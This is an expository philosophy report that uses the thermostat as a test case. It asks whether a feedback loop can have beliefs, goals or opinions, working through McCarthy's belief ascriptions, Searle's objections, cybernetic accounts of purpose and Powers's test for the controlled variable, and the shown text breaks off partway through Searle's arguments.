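# Can a feedback loop have an opinion? The thermostat as a test case

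## What does a thermostat do, and what would it take for it to have an opinion?

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature by switching a heater on and off. It registers how warm the room is and acts when the temperature drifts too far from its setting. People do something that looks similar when they believe a room is cold, want it warmer and get up to turn on the heating. Since the 1970s, philosophers of mind and computer scientists have used the thermostat as a test case in a dispute over whether such a device also believes or wants something, if only in a very small way.

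In the best-known exchange on this question, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that one may legitimately ascribe three beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. The philosopher Searle (1980) replied in *Minds, brains, and programs* that any theory with that result is false. If a thermostat has beliefs, having beliefs takes very little, and if it has none, a theory of belief ought to explain what it lacks.

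### One thermostat, one room

Suppose the dial stands at 20 °C. The thermostat turns the heat on when the room falls below 19 °C, turns it off when the room rises above 21 °C, and in between leaves the heat as it was. The room leaks warmth in proportion to how much warmer it is than the air outside. Its temperature T, with time in hours, obeys

dT/dt = −0.1(T − outside) + 4u

where u is 1 while the heat is on and 0 while it is off. With 0 °C outside and the heat off, a room at 20 °C loses 2 degrees an hour. With the heat on it still loses those 2 but gains 4, so it warms by 2 degrees an hour. The band from 19 to 21 is 2 degrees wide, which suggests about an hour in each direction.

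The exact solution agrees. While the heat is on, the room heads for 40 °C, the temperature at which the losses would cancel the heater's output. Starting from 19 °C, it follows

T(t) = 40 − 21e^(−0.1t)

and reaches 21 °C when 21e^(−0.1t) has shrunk to 19, which happens after 10 ln(21/19), or about 1.0 hours. With the heat off, the room starts at 21 °C and decays towards 0 °C along T(t) = 21e^(−0.1t), and it gets down to 19 °C after 10 ln(21/19) hours again. (The two times match only because 20 happens to lie halfway between 0 and 40.) Both curves are instances of the general formulas in Chennai Mathematical Institute's *Hybrid automata*.

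According to the University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control*, almost all domestic thermostats use on-off control, and designers keep the two switching temperatures apart so that noise near the set point does not repeatedly turn the heater on and off. Lygeros's *Lecture Notes on Hybrid Systems* analyzes a nearly identical thermostat and adds a mathematical reason: with a single switching temperature, the equation has no solution. At 20 °C the heat would go off, the room would cool, the heat would come on, and the room would warm, with no time passing between steps. Because of the gap, the heat may be either on or off at 20 °C, depending on which threshold the room crossed last, so the thermostat has one bit of memory.

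Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of a textbook, uses a household furnace to introduce engineers' standard names for the parts. The sensor measures the temperature. The set point is the value the controller acts to maintain, here 20 °C. A comparison subtracts the reading from the set point to produce the error signal, so a reading of 18.9 °C gives an error of +1.1. The switch turns the heat on when the error rises above +1 and off when it falls below −1. The return path runs through the room, outside the box on the wall, as the heater warms the air and the air warms the sensor.

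The return path makes the system a feedback loop, in which a device measures the effect of its own action and uses the measurement to adjust that action. A simple timer, by contrast, could run the same heater on a fixed cycle of one hour on and one hour off. On a day when it is 0 °C outside, nobody in the room could tell the timer from the thermostat, but in other weather they could, because the timer would not adjust the heating.

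| Outside | Heat on, then off (thermostat) | Room with thermostat | Room with timer, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 °C | 2 hours, then 40 minutes | 19 to 21 °C | 10 °C |
| 0 °C | 1 hour, then 1 hour | 19 to 21 °C | 20 °C |
| 10 °C | 40 minutes, then 2 hours | 19 to 21 °C | 30 °C |

No part of the thermostat measures the weather. It compensates all the same, because the weather changes how soon the room reaches each threshold. Engineers call the timer's method open-loop control, since nothing about the room gets back to it. (Feedback does not make a heater stronger, though. At −25 °C outside, this one could run without a break and the room would settle at 15 °C.)

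Caltech's online chapter on feedback defines it more symmetrically, as two or more systems connected so that each influences the other. By that definition, the room is as much a part of the loop as the thermostat is, and a thermostat still in its box is not part of any loop, even if its dial is set to 20. This slightly complicates the idea that a loop can have an opinion, because an opinion has to belong to something. The device is the natural candidate, since it does the comparing, and most of the literature treats the opinion as the device's.

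### Beliefs, desires and opinions

People readily describe thermostats in mental terms. Lygeros writes that his thermostat "is trying" to keep the room at around 20 degrees. McCarthy (1983) copied into his notes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left on a cold window sill will "think" the entire room is cold. That warning is useful even to readers who don't believe blankets have minds. It is an as-if attribution, which describes a system as though it had beliefs or goals and leaves open whether it really has them. Whether a thermostat really has beliefs or goals depends on what beliefs and goals are.

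An intentional state is a state that is about something. Maria's belief that the window is open is about the window, and her hope for rain is about the weather. The modern discussion starts with Franz Brentano, who held in 1874 that every mental phenomenon is directed at something in this way (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Searle disagrees, because a person can be anxious without being anxious about anything. In ordinary English "intentional" means "on purpose", so Kissine (2007) follows Searle in capitalizing the word when it means "about something". Everything done on purpose involves states that are about something, but many such states, including Maria's belief, involve no plan to act.

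Beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is as the person believes it to be, whereas a desire is satisfied only when the world comes to match it. Suppose Tom believes the kitchen is warm and wants it to be warm, then walks in and finds it cold. He should drop the belief, but he has no such reason to drop the desire, and he may well light the stove. Kissine, reporting Searle, describes the difference in terms of whether the mind or the world is responsible when the two fail to fit.

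The distinction carries over easily to machines. *Direction of fit*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a handshaking robot that starts each handshake with a prior, or expectation, and has a single parameter that sets how far contact with the other hand changes that prior. When the parameter is low, the prior stays fixed and the robot grips forcefully to make the handshake match it, but when the parameter is high, the prior changes to match the other hand and the grip goes limp. A thermostat is a appealing example largely because it has something like both settings at once, with a sensor reading that follows the room and a fixed set point that the heater changes the room to match. But direction of fit classifies states that are already about something, so it doesn't settle whether a sensor reading is about the room or merely varies with it. The distinction is also contested for humans.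 Sobel and Copp's *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* rejects it as a way of saying what beliefs and desires are.

An evaluative state is a state in which something counts as good or bad for the one who has it, such as wanting, liking or caring. A visitor who shivers in a museum store and longs for the café is in an evaluative state, while a caretaker who keeps the store at 12 °C because his contract requires it maintains the temperature without liking it. In *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) report two leading conceptions of desire. If a desire is a state that moves its owner to bring about a result, then a set point wired to a heater seems at least distantly related to one. If a desire is a positive evaluation, the wiring is very little evidence of desire, because the caretaker's routine has the same effect on the room as a love of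 cold air would.

"Opinion" has no comparable technical history, so this report defines it as a belief or evaluation that belongs to its holder, can be mistaken or contested, and can be revised. For example, Ahmed thinks the office is too cold to work in, his colleague disagrees, and Ahmed changes his mind when he discovers that he has a fever. An opinion in this sense requires more than a bare belief or desire, including the possibility of disagreement with others. Two thermostats with different settings in one room would work against each other, but they would disagree only if each had a view that the other could contest.

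People often call opinions subjective, which can mean two things. A state can be subjective in the sense that it belongs to someone's own perspective, or in the sense that it feels like something to be in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a state that is subjective in the first sense but not always in the second: a person may want to propose to his partner for months before he does. The desire is his throughout, even when his mind is on something else and he is not conscious of it. A toothache is subjective in both senses. So even if someone could show that thermostats feel nothing, that would not by itself show that they have no beliefs.

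### The sufficiency claim

The sufficiency claim is that measuring the effect of its own action and using the measurement to adjust that action is enough to give any device at least one intentional or evaluative state. Someone could accept this for intentional states only, granting a thermostat something like a belief while denying that anything is good or bad for it. An opinion is a kind of belief or evaluation that must also be open to contest and revision, so a thermostat could lack an opinion even if the sufficiency claim is true. If the claim is false, a feedback loop alone is not enough even for an intentional or evaluative state.

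Two more modest claims sound similar to the claim that feedback is sufficient for a mind. One is that feedback is necessary for a mind, and the other is that minds are built from many feedback loops, suitably combined. Either could be true even if a single thermostat has no mental life. Human thought needs a supply of blood and brains are built from cells, but it doesn't follow that a pump thinks or that one cell has opinions. One mindless thermostat is enough to refute the sufficiency claim, whereas refuting the necessity claim would take a mind that never adjusts what it does in light of the results.

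Searle, writing about computer programs and not feedback, argues that running a program is not sufficient for understanding. He then says separately that nobody has given a reason to think it is necessary, or even that it contributes significantly. Much loose talk about feedback and the mind would improve if people drew the same distinctions. McCarthy ascribes beliefs to a machine when doing so usefully expresses what someone knows about the machine. He does not claim that having a feedback loop is sufficient for having beliefs, although readers could easily take him to.

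### The thermostat objection

Philosophers have used the thermostat mostly as a weapon against theories of mind. The objection has the same form whichever theory it targets:

1. The theory implies that anything with a certain feature has beliefs or desires.
2. Thermostats have that feature.
3. Thermostats have no beliefs or desires.
4. Therefore the theory is false.

The feature might be a feedback loop, a certain kind of behaviour, or a program. The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the theory has to reject a premise. Searle, who gave the classic statement of the objection, openly asserts without argument that thermostats have no beliefs, and takes this as one of the facts from which the study of the mind begins. That is reasonable, since every inquiry starts from some clear cases, but inquiry sometimes overturns them. People were once sure that whales were fish, and zoologists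 rejected that belief rather than change their classification.

Another version of Searle's objection applies even if thermostats do have beliefs. He says that the mind would then be everywhere, and the theory would have failed to explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. This objection works only if the theory was supposed to explain that difference.

A defender of the theory can deny that it implies thermostats have beliefs by pointing to a further condition that thermostats fail to meet. McCarthy (1980) takes this approach with telephones, light switches and calculators. He replies to Searle that he never held that all machines have beliefs, only that ascribing beliefs to a system is worthwhile when that is the best way to express what someone knows about it. But engineers can often build machines that meet the added conditions. If a believer must learn from experience,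 for instance, Pearson describes existing thermostats that use a motion detector to track when people are at home and adjust the set point to the pattern. Much stricter conditions could start to exclude dogs and infants.

The other way is to accept that thermostats have beliefs or desires in a minimal sense. McCarthy (1983) recommends asking about mental qualities one at a time instead of asking whether a machine has a mind. A thermostat might then have a belief about the room and lack nearly every other mental quality that people have. This answers the objection that the theory is false, but only by rejecting a premise that Searle thinks nobody should give up. The objection that the theory is too weak remains, at least until its defender explains how much has to be added to get from the thermostat to a person. The defender also has to show that "belief" means the same thing in both cases.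 If it doesn't, saying that a thermostat has a belief in the minimal sense only means that it behaves as if it had one.

Anyone who claims that being a feedback loop is sufficient for having a belief or desire has to accept that a thermostat has at least one, and then say which of its workings amounts to one. A thermostat with its heater running is a feedback loop if anything is, and adding a further condition would concede that the loop alone is not enough.

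## Does correcting errors give a device a goal?

A goal seems to be the easiest mental state to find in a thermostat, because it is hard to describe how the device works without mentioning what the heating is for. If that goal really belongs to the thermostat, the device has something close to a desire, which would be a first step towards establishing the sufficiency claim.

### Purpose as negative feedback

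Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) made the classic case for goals in machines in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, an essay that helped found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

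Teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had a bad reputation in 1943 because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought purpose did not require this. The signals a torpedo receives now are enough to steer it towards a ship it will hit in a minute. They classified behaviour only by what goes into an object and what comes out, and deliberately ignored how the object is built. The essay never mentions a thermostat, but one is easy to place in its scheme.

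| Division | What decides it | Examples in the essay | Thermostat with heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object supplies the energy of its output | A soaring bird is passive | Active |
| Purposeful or not | Whether one may interpret the behaviour as directed to a final condition | A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful; a clock and a roulette wheel are not | Purposeful |
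| Feedback or not | Whether signals from the goal modify the behaviour on the way | A machine tracking a light has feedback; a snake's strike does not | Feedback |
| Predictive or not | Whether the behaviour extrapolates | A cat runs to where the mouse will be; an amoeba merely follows a source | Not predictive |

The box on the wall would probably count as passive by itself, since it only controls energy that stays outside it. With its heater included, the thermostat is in the same class as the amoeba. A thermostat that started heating early because the temperature was falling fast would be in the same class as the cat.

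Rosenblueth and colleagues use "feedback" to mean negative feedback, in which the margin of error controls the behaviour, and they use "teleological" as a synonym for "controlled by negative feedback". Their most striking evidence is a medical comparison. A machine that chases a moving light and overcorrects will swing further and further to each side until it misses. A patient with damage to the cerebellum who tries to lift a glass of water to his mouth does much the same, and spills the water. The similarity is a good reason to look for feedback circuits in the cerebellum, but it is weak evidence that the machine wants the light in the way the patient wants the water, because two systems can fail in the same way even if they share only the circuit that steers them.

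The weak spot in the scheme is the phrase "may be interpreted". Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that it is vague, but defend it by pointing to voluntary action, where they take purpose to be a physiological fact. Someone who decides to drink chooses the act of drinking, and the muscle movements follow. Because that defence concerns people, saying that a thermostat's behaviour "may be interpreted as directed to a goal" could still mean only that we describe the thermostat as if it had one.

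### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the scheme in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), which *Philosophy of Science* published in the same issue as a reply and his rejoinder. One of his complaints was that the essay counts any change of an entity relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a motionless object is behaving when others move around it. This does little to weaken the scheme, which would class a statue in a busy square as passive because the statue supplies no energy.

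Taylor's complaint about the word "correlation" is more fundamental. The essay defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation with some other object or event, but it never explains what a correlation is. In the ordinary sense, almost any process ends with one thing in some relation to another. A clock, for instance, eventually runs down, and its hands stop at a particular number. Rosenblueth and colleagues say a clock has no final condition towards which it strives, but their definition doesn't obviously rule out that stopped position as a goal. Taylor suspected that people could not identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

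Rosenblueth and Wiener replied without Bigelow in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in the essay. They still held that purpose should be judged from outside, by the act, whatever the thing performing it is made of. They also complained that Taylor had offered no account of purpose himself. He accepted the criticism and proposed that behaviour is purposeful when an agent does it out of a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. The belief can be tacit. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, even if he never thought about it.

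Neither Taylor's account of purpose nor Rosenblueth and Wiener's lets us conclude that a thermostat wants something because it corrects errors. On Taylor's account, a thermostat would need desires before it could have a purpose, so we can't start from its purpose to argue that it has desires. The thermostat does have a purpose under Rosenblueth and Wiener's definition, but that definition doesn't mention desire, so meeting it doesn't show that the thermostat wants anything.

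### A room that never reaches 20 °C

Rosenblueth and colleagues write that an object needs signals from its goal at some time in order to attain it. This fits a torpedo, whose target exists all along, but not a thermostat in a cold room. The thermostat's supposed goal is the room at 20 °C, and while the room is at 15 °C, that state does not exist and cannot send a signal. If it is −25 °C outside and the heater can get the room no warmer than 15 °C, the supposed goal never exists at all.

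The natural solution is to treat the dial setting as the goal. The dial stays at 20 °C whatever the room is doing, and the thermostat can compare readings with that setting even if the two never match. But this abandons the method of Rosenblueth and colleagues, which was to study an object's behavior without examining its inside. From the outside, a thermostat that heats all night at −25 °C looks exactly like a heater with a jammed switch. An observer could tell them apart only in milder weather. With the heat on, the room warms toward a temperature 40 degrees above the outside air. Once it is warmer than −19 °C outside, the room will therefore reach 21 °C and the thermostat will turn the heating off, while the jammed heater will keep running. On the cold night itself, the only basis for attributing a goal to the thermostat is how it is built, or what it would do in other conditions.

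A stored set point also works only for something the device can measure. Suppose Ingrid digs up her garden for a chest of coins that nobody buried. No coins are there to send her a signal, and it would be a stretch to say that she has a dial set to "chest". She digs because she believes there are coins, and we have to say what she has in mind to state her goal. A torpedo that homes in on noise has no such thought. If it is fired into an empty sea, nothing in its circuits makes "looking for a ship" a better description of what it is doing than "looking for a loud noise".

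### Three goals for one thermostat

The same difficulty arises when the thermostat works properly. Many older thermostats sense temperature with a strip of two bonded metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as its temperature changes. When it cools far enough, it closes a switch that starts the heating. In ordinary use, the air stays close to 20 °C, the strip stays close to a certain bend, and the switch reopens after it closes. The behaviour therefore fits at least three goals: keeping the air at 20 °C, keeping the strip at that bend, and keeping the switch from closing.

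One idea for choosing among them is older than cybernetics. In 1917 Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, distinguished a tendency to equilibrium from a tendency to maintain equilibrium. A clock tends to equilibrium in that it runs down. It would tend to maintain the tension of its spring only if a further mechanism rewound the spring whenever it ran low, and the proof of such a mechanism would be that its action was "regularly complementary to varying disturbances". This gives a reason, which the 1943 essay lacks, for denying that a stopped clock has reached its goal. (Taylor pointed out that Perry had already examined virtually the same thesis as the cyberneticians, with the thermostat as an example.)

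William Powers, who brought control engineering into psychology, made a similar idea quantitative. In 1978 he complained that the existing arguments about inner purposes, including his own and those in the 1943 essay, were all qualitative and had settled nothing. In *Living Control Systems* (1989), a collection of his papers, he wrote that a control system controls its input, not its output.

A thermostat controls its input, the temperature at its sensor. The amount of heat supplied varies with the weather, while that temperature stays in the same narrow band.

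A controller that varied its heat smoothly would show this more exactly. Let r be the set point, p the sensor reading, and d the temperature that the room would have without heating. Suppose the heater adds h degrees, where h is 50 times the error:

h = 50(r − p)

p = d + h

Solving these for the reading gives

p = (50r + d)/51

With r at 20 and d at 0, the reading is 19.6 °C. If the weather then raises d to 10, the heater's contribution falls from 19.6 degrees to 9.8, so the reading rises only to 19.8 °C. The disturbance changes the output by nearly 10 degrees but the input by only 0.2. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin describes whole organisms as collections of negative feedback systems that control what they perceive.

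Powers's test for the controlled variable uses this difference. The experimenter guesses which quantity a system controls, works out how far a disturbance would move that quantity if nothing opposed it, and then applies the disturbance. If the quantity moves about as far as predicted, the guess was wrong. If it moves much less, the experimenter checks that the system's own action is cancelling the disturbance and that control fails when the system can't sense the quantity. An unheated room fails this test, because if the weather turns 10 degrees warmer and stays that way, the room ends up 10 degrees warmer too. The room does drift back to its old temperature after someone lights a fire and lets it go out, so drifting back isn't enough to show control.

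This test distinguishes between the thermostat's three supposed goals. If you open a window, the heater runs for longer and the air stays between 19 and 21 °C, so "keep the air at 20" passes at first. But suppose you put a small lamp next to the thermostat, so that the strip is always 5 degrees warmer than the air in the rest of the room. The strip still goes back and forth between 19 and 21 °C, so the air goes back and forth between 14 and 16 °C. The thermostat has cancelled the lamp's effect on the strip by letting the room get colder, so strictly speaking it never controlled the temperature of the room.

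The thermostat doesn't control the temperature of the strip either. If we remove the lamp and fit a small spring that bends the strip towards the switch as much as 3 degrees of cooling would, the heating comes on at 22 °C and goes off at 24 °C. The strip's temperature range has risen by 3 degrees, but its bend stays within the same range as before.

"Keep the switch from closing" is the worst candidate for the thermostat's goal. When the outside temperature falls from 0 °C to −10 °C, the switch goes from being closed half the time to three quarters of the time. The thermostat does nothing to cancel the increase, because it corrects the bend by closing the switch.

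That leaves the bend of the metal strip as the possible goal, although people don't buy thermostats to control that. The device could instead be controlling the gap between the strip and the contact it has to touch. In many of these thermostats, turning the dial moves the contact. We can describe this as giving the device a new goal, a different bend, or equally well as disturbing the gap, which the device has always controlled and now restores by heating the room. Both descriptions predict the same movements. To use the test, someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a disturbance and what counts as a change of set point, and people usually decide this by asking what the dial is for.

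The test rules out the goal that almost everyone would name, a room at 20 °C. The obvious explanation is that this goal is the owner's. Nahas (2025) makes a general argument of this kind in *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis on purpose in biology. A knife has a purpose because a maker or user gave it one, whereas an organism's own activity is directed towards its growth, survival and reproduction. Nahas argues that cybernetic accounts fail because a goal must originate in an agent to whom one can ascribe it. A defender of the thermostat might answer that the bend, at least, is not the owner's goal, since the owner has probably never heard of the strip. That is true, but it makes the bend an unpromising candidate for a desire, because it is hard to see why keeping that quantity steady should matter to anything.

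### Belief-like and desire-like states

In *The Mind as a Control System* (1993), the philosopher Aaron Sloman looks at how the thermostat's states work together rather than asking for its one true goal. The room's temperature changes the bend of the strip, a state Sloman calls belief-like. The knob's setting, together with the strip, changes the room's temperature, and he calls that setting desire-like. He thinks it silly to argue about whether the thermostat really has desires. "Belief-like" and "desire-like" are provisional labels for two causal roles, to be used until there is a theory with better ones.

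The labels describe a real distinction, because the thermostat's knob setting and the temperature of its strip can vary independently and do different jobs. Someone can turn the knob without warming the strip, and sunlight can warm the strip while the knob stays where it is. A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, but no part of the marble or the bowl holds the bottom as a target while the marble is somewhere else. On this view, the thermostat has more in common with a person than the marble does, though not necessarily much more.

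Sloman thinks the important differences between systems are in their architecture, meaning which states a system can have at the same time, how those states are structured, and how they affect one another. A person has many desires at once, and some of them conflict. People also make plans, suppose things they don't believe, and gain and lose desires, and their architecture changes as they learn. Much of this involves feedback, but the presence of feedback does not distinguish one such architecture from another. A hundred thermostats in a hundred rooms have two hundred states instead of two, but they still cannot make a plan.

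Sloman proposes asking how much of the surrounding architecture a device has, instead of asking a yes-or-no question. A thermostat has very little. The proposal is less helpful for deciding how much architecture a state needs before it counts as a goal rather than something like one. The claim that the loop alone is enough for a goal depends on where that threshold lies.

### Is a thermostat an agent?

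Recent writers still disagree about how to classify the thermostat. *Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems* (2025), a conference paper, uses regulation to explain what it is for a state to be about something. A feedback system keeps some variable within bounds, so its activity can succeed or fail, and the paper treats this as enough for a thin kind of directedness. It ranks the thermostat lowest on its scale, with activity that is about a single quantity.

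However, the author also says that thermostats fall short of genuine intentionality. Feedback control is only one of the paper's six conditions, and by the author's account the thermostat fails three of the others: it does not learn, it has too few responses for the disturbances it may meet, and it does not vary its response appropriately across situations. The first two judgments seem right for a device with fixed thresholds and a heater that can only be on or off. The third is harsh, because a thermostat adjusts its heating to weather it has never met before. The author describes the account as one of how systems behave as if they were about something, without implying that they truly are, so it is still an as-if attribution, but with stricter conditions.

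Textbook AI applies the word "agent" more broadly. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) summarizes the five kinds of agent described by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. A simple reflex agent applies fixed rules to whatever it currently perceives, and the thermostat is a standard example. A model-based reflex agent also keeps an internal record, like a robot vacuum that tracks where it has already been. A goal-based agent works out which of its possible actions would achieve an aim, and a utility-based agent picks the action with the best expected outcome. The fifth kind learns. A thermostat with two thresholds is not quite a simple reflex agent, since at 20 °C its behaviour depends on one remembered bit as well as the current reading, but it is far from being a goal-based agent. This classification therefore counts the thermostat as an agent but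 reserves goals for more elaborate machines, whereas Rosenblueth and colleagues attributed goals to anything with the right kind of feedback.

Adlam and her co-authors use a notion of agency that excludes thermostats. Their agents must build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the best one. They imagine someone deciding whether to walk to campus with an 80% chance of rain. If walking in the rain is worth −5 and walking in the dry is worth +5, then walking has an expected value of 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, and the person should take the bus if its expected value is higher. A thermostat that turns the heat on at 19 °C does not compare this with leaving it off. Adlam and her colleagues chose this notion because they are interested in human deliberation, and they do not claim that it is the only correct one, so their paper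 gives no reason to deny that thermostats are agents in the textbook's sense.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper about AI assistants, argues that every agent needs at least some perception, intent, constraint, and feedback, and some way of weighing what matters in the situation. Ferreira credits Rosenblueth and colleagues with showing how feedback can regulate behaviour once a target is active, but objects that feedback does not explain how one of several possible targets becomes significant. By Ferreira's standard, a thermostat is not an agent. It has perception and feedback, and its set point might pass for a rudimentary intent, but it cannot weigh what matters. A householder who wants both a warm room and a small gas bill has to work out which matters more today, and a thermostat has no way to compare the two.

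## Why did McCarthy say that thermostats have beliefs, and why did Searle reject it?

McCarthy, who worked on artificial intelligence at Stanford, started from what people need to say about machines, whereas the cyberneticians looked for goals in how a device behaves. Suppose a computer that many people share refuses to run one user's program. A programmer with the complete listing could in principle trace what happened without mentioning beliefs. But she usually can't see what state the machine is in, and simulating it together with its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. It may be quicker to guess that the system wrongly believes the user has used up his quota, and then look for the cause of the mistake.

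McCarthy calls it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is easy but not very useful, because we already know how it works.

### A list of beliefs and a way to judge it

McCarthy's basic tool is a belief predicate, B(s, p), which is true when the machine, in state s, believes the sentence p. For a device whose workings we know, we can write this predicate by hand, by listing the device's states and putting sentences next to them. Nothing so far rules out a silly list, such as one with "Napoleon won at Waterloo" next to every state of the thermostat.

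McCarthy thinks it is impossible to find a general formula that gives the beliefs of any machine in any surroundings. He instead defines a second-order predicate, β(W, M, B), which is true when B is a good notion of belief for the machine M in the world W. It is second-order because B is itself a predicate. A good B ascribes the beliefs that M would have by our ordinary ideas about belief, whether or not those beliefs are true. In practice, someone proposes a whole list of the machine's beliefs and other people criticize it. The machine believes p in a given state if all the reasonably good lists agree that it does.

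McCarthy states a machine's beliefs as sentences in whatever language we find convenient, and the machine doesn't have to contain those sentences. This lets him discuss the beliefs of dogs, corporations and thermostats in the same terms.

McCarthy's thermostat works like the one described earlier, with a margin of one degree on either side of the setting. He ascribes three beliefs to it. With the dial at 20 °C, it believes the room is too cold below 19, too hot above 21, and OK in between. He also ascribes one goal, that the room should be OK. He gives seven criteria for judging a list like this, and the results for the thermostat are as follows.

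| What a good list of beliefs does | The thermostat's list |
|---|---|
| Includes obvious consequences of the beliefs on it | "Too cold" does not bring "not too hot" with it, because the thermostat does no reasoning |
| Changes sensibly, through inference, messages or observation, and not too fast | Changes only through observation, when the reading crosses 19 or 21 °C |
| Is as consistent as possible | Consistent, with one belief at a time |
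| Makes the machine's behaviour rational, given its goals | The thermostat calls for heat when it believes the room is too cold |
| Includes what the machine asserts, unless it is lying | Nothing to include, since the thermostat only sends commands |
| Sometimes includes beliefs about the machine's own beliefs | None |
| Is as short as it can be while accounting for behaviour and internal changes | Three sentences and a goal |

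The thermostat meets McCarthy's criteria for belief, but partly because it can't fail several of them. It doesn't reason, so it can't reason badly, and it has only one belief at a time, so it can't hold contradictory beliefs. McCarthy wants the criteria to stay rather vague so that they cover a family of cases.

The match with behaviour is also less exact than it looks. The heat may be either on or off at 20 °C, but the list gives "The room is OK" in both cases, so it can't explain why the heater is running in one of them. McCarthy's thermostat avoids this problem by sending a message only when the room is too hot or too cold, which leaves the furnace to remember the last one. If the memory is in the thermostat's own switch, a complete list seems to need another sentence, such as "The heat is on". That is a belief he explicitly denies it. The thermostat, he writes, "has no opinion" on the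 state of the heating, and he adds that it has none on the weather or the victor at Waterloo. (He uses "opinion" here simply to mean a belief. He doesn't claim that anyone could contest the thermostat's three beliefs, or talk it out of them.)

McCarthy also considers a richer list of beliefs, one about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. If the thermostat believes that the room is at 18.5 °C and should be at 20, an obvious consequence is that the room is too cold, so the richer list ought to include the three original beliefs too. His rule is to prefer the shorter list if it accounts for just as much. The shorter list accounts for every message to the furnace. But the strip keeps bending as the room warms from 19.5 to 20.5 °C, and this counts as a change in what the thermostat believes only on the richer list. McCarthy says it isn't clear which list is better, although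 he would use the richer one to discuss errors in the thermometer.

### How much McCarthy claims

McCarthy says that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat has only a modest intellectual benefit, and that he does it partly to provoke people who regard talk of machine beliefs as sloppy thinking. He sees more benefit in considering all possible thermostats together. The same three beliefs and goal apply whether a thermostat uses a metal strip or an electronic sensor, while a description of the mechanism has to change from model to model.

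McCarthy limits the claim further. He says the thermostat believes that the room is too cold, but that we don't have to say it understands the concept "too cold". The structure of the sentence comes from our language. When Maria believes that the room is too cold, she can use the same concept to think that the soup is too cold, or that the room was too cold yesterday. The thermostat can't do this, and McCarthy doesn't suggest that it can.

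Suppose someone cuts the wires between the thermostat and the furnace. McCarthy would still like to say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because this may help with the repair. If the room is freezing and the thermostat knows it, the fault must be somewhere after the thermostat, such as in the wiring or the furnace. If the thermostat believes the room is warm, the fault is in the thermostat. McCarthy justifies this way of talking by saying that we are entitled to regard the device as a broken temperature control system, and not only as a collection of parts.

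This case makes it harder to use McCarthy's account to support the sufficiency claim. A thermostat with cut wires is not in a feedback loop, since its readings no longer affect the heater, yet on his account it keeps its beliefs. It has them because its states fit a description worth using, not because it is in a working loop. That description still refers to a loop, though, the one the thermostat would be part of if someone mended the wires.

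McCarthy expected that a different description would rarely fit just as well. He compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, where codebreakers almost never find two different solutions unless the message is very short. In his notes on Searle, McCarthy (1986) says that a simple substitution cipher has a unique solution at around 20 letters. Later that year, in a letter to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, McCarthy (1986) offered a longer message with two solutions. One is "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" (the prisoner is dead, he said nothing). The *m* in *mort* appears nowhere else in the message, so a codebreaker could equally well read *fort*, which would make the prisoner strong instead of dead.

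The thermostat is like a very short message, because each of its three beliefs does only one job and we can reinterpret them about as freely as that *m*. "The strip has bent too far" and "The sensor is too cold" fit its behaviour as well as "The room is too cold" does. McCarthy prefers lists that apply to a whole family of machines. This counts against the strip, since electronic thermostats don't have one, but every thermostat has a sensor. In his letter, he predicts a single reading for reasonably elaborate robots, and a thermostat is not elaborate. This could be a serious problem for him, because if a machine believes only what all the reasonably good lists agree on, and the good lists for the thermostat have no sentence in common, then the thermostat believes nothing.

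McCarthy could reply that the list about the room is the best one because the thermostat is there to heat the room. That is true, but it has that purpose because somebody bought it for that.

### Searle's three arguments

Searle's paper is mostly about computer programs. He imagines himself in a room, following English rules for matching Chinese symbols he doesn't understand, and giving answers that nobody outside could tell from a native speaker's. He is running the program but still understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. He brings up thermostats when he considers the reply that the whole room understands Chinese even though he doesn't. He thinks anyone who accepts this reply would also have to find understanding in stomachs and livers, and he quotes McCarthy's remark about thermostats as an example of how AI researchers blur the distinction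 between things that have minds and things that don't.

One of Searle's arguments is just the assertion that thermostats have no beliefs. He does, however, rule out the idea that everything must understand at least a little because understanding comes in degrees. He understands English better than French, and French better than German, but he understands no Chinese at all, and his car understands nothing. He is right that a property can come in degrees and still be absent from some things. Films vary in length, for example, but a teapot has no running time. This leaves open whether a thermostat has beliefs to a very small degree or not at all.

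Searle also appeals to what real beliefs are like. He asks readers to think hard for a minute about what it would take for the piece of metal on the wall to have beliefs that could be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic, rational or superstitious. An on-off thermostat has nothing like this range. It does the same thing at 5 °C as at 18.9 °C, so nothing about it corresponds to being surer that the colder room is too cold. A thermostat with three sensors might come closer, because it could wait when they disagreed. That is a little like being unsure, though it is harder to see what would correspond to being nervous.

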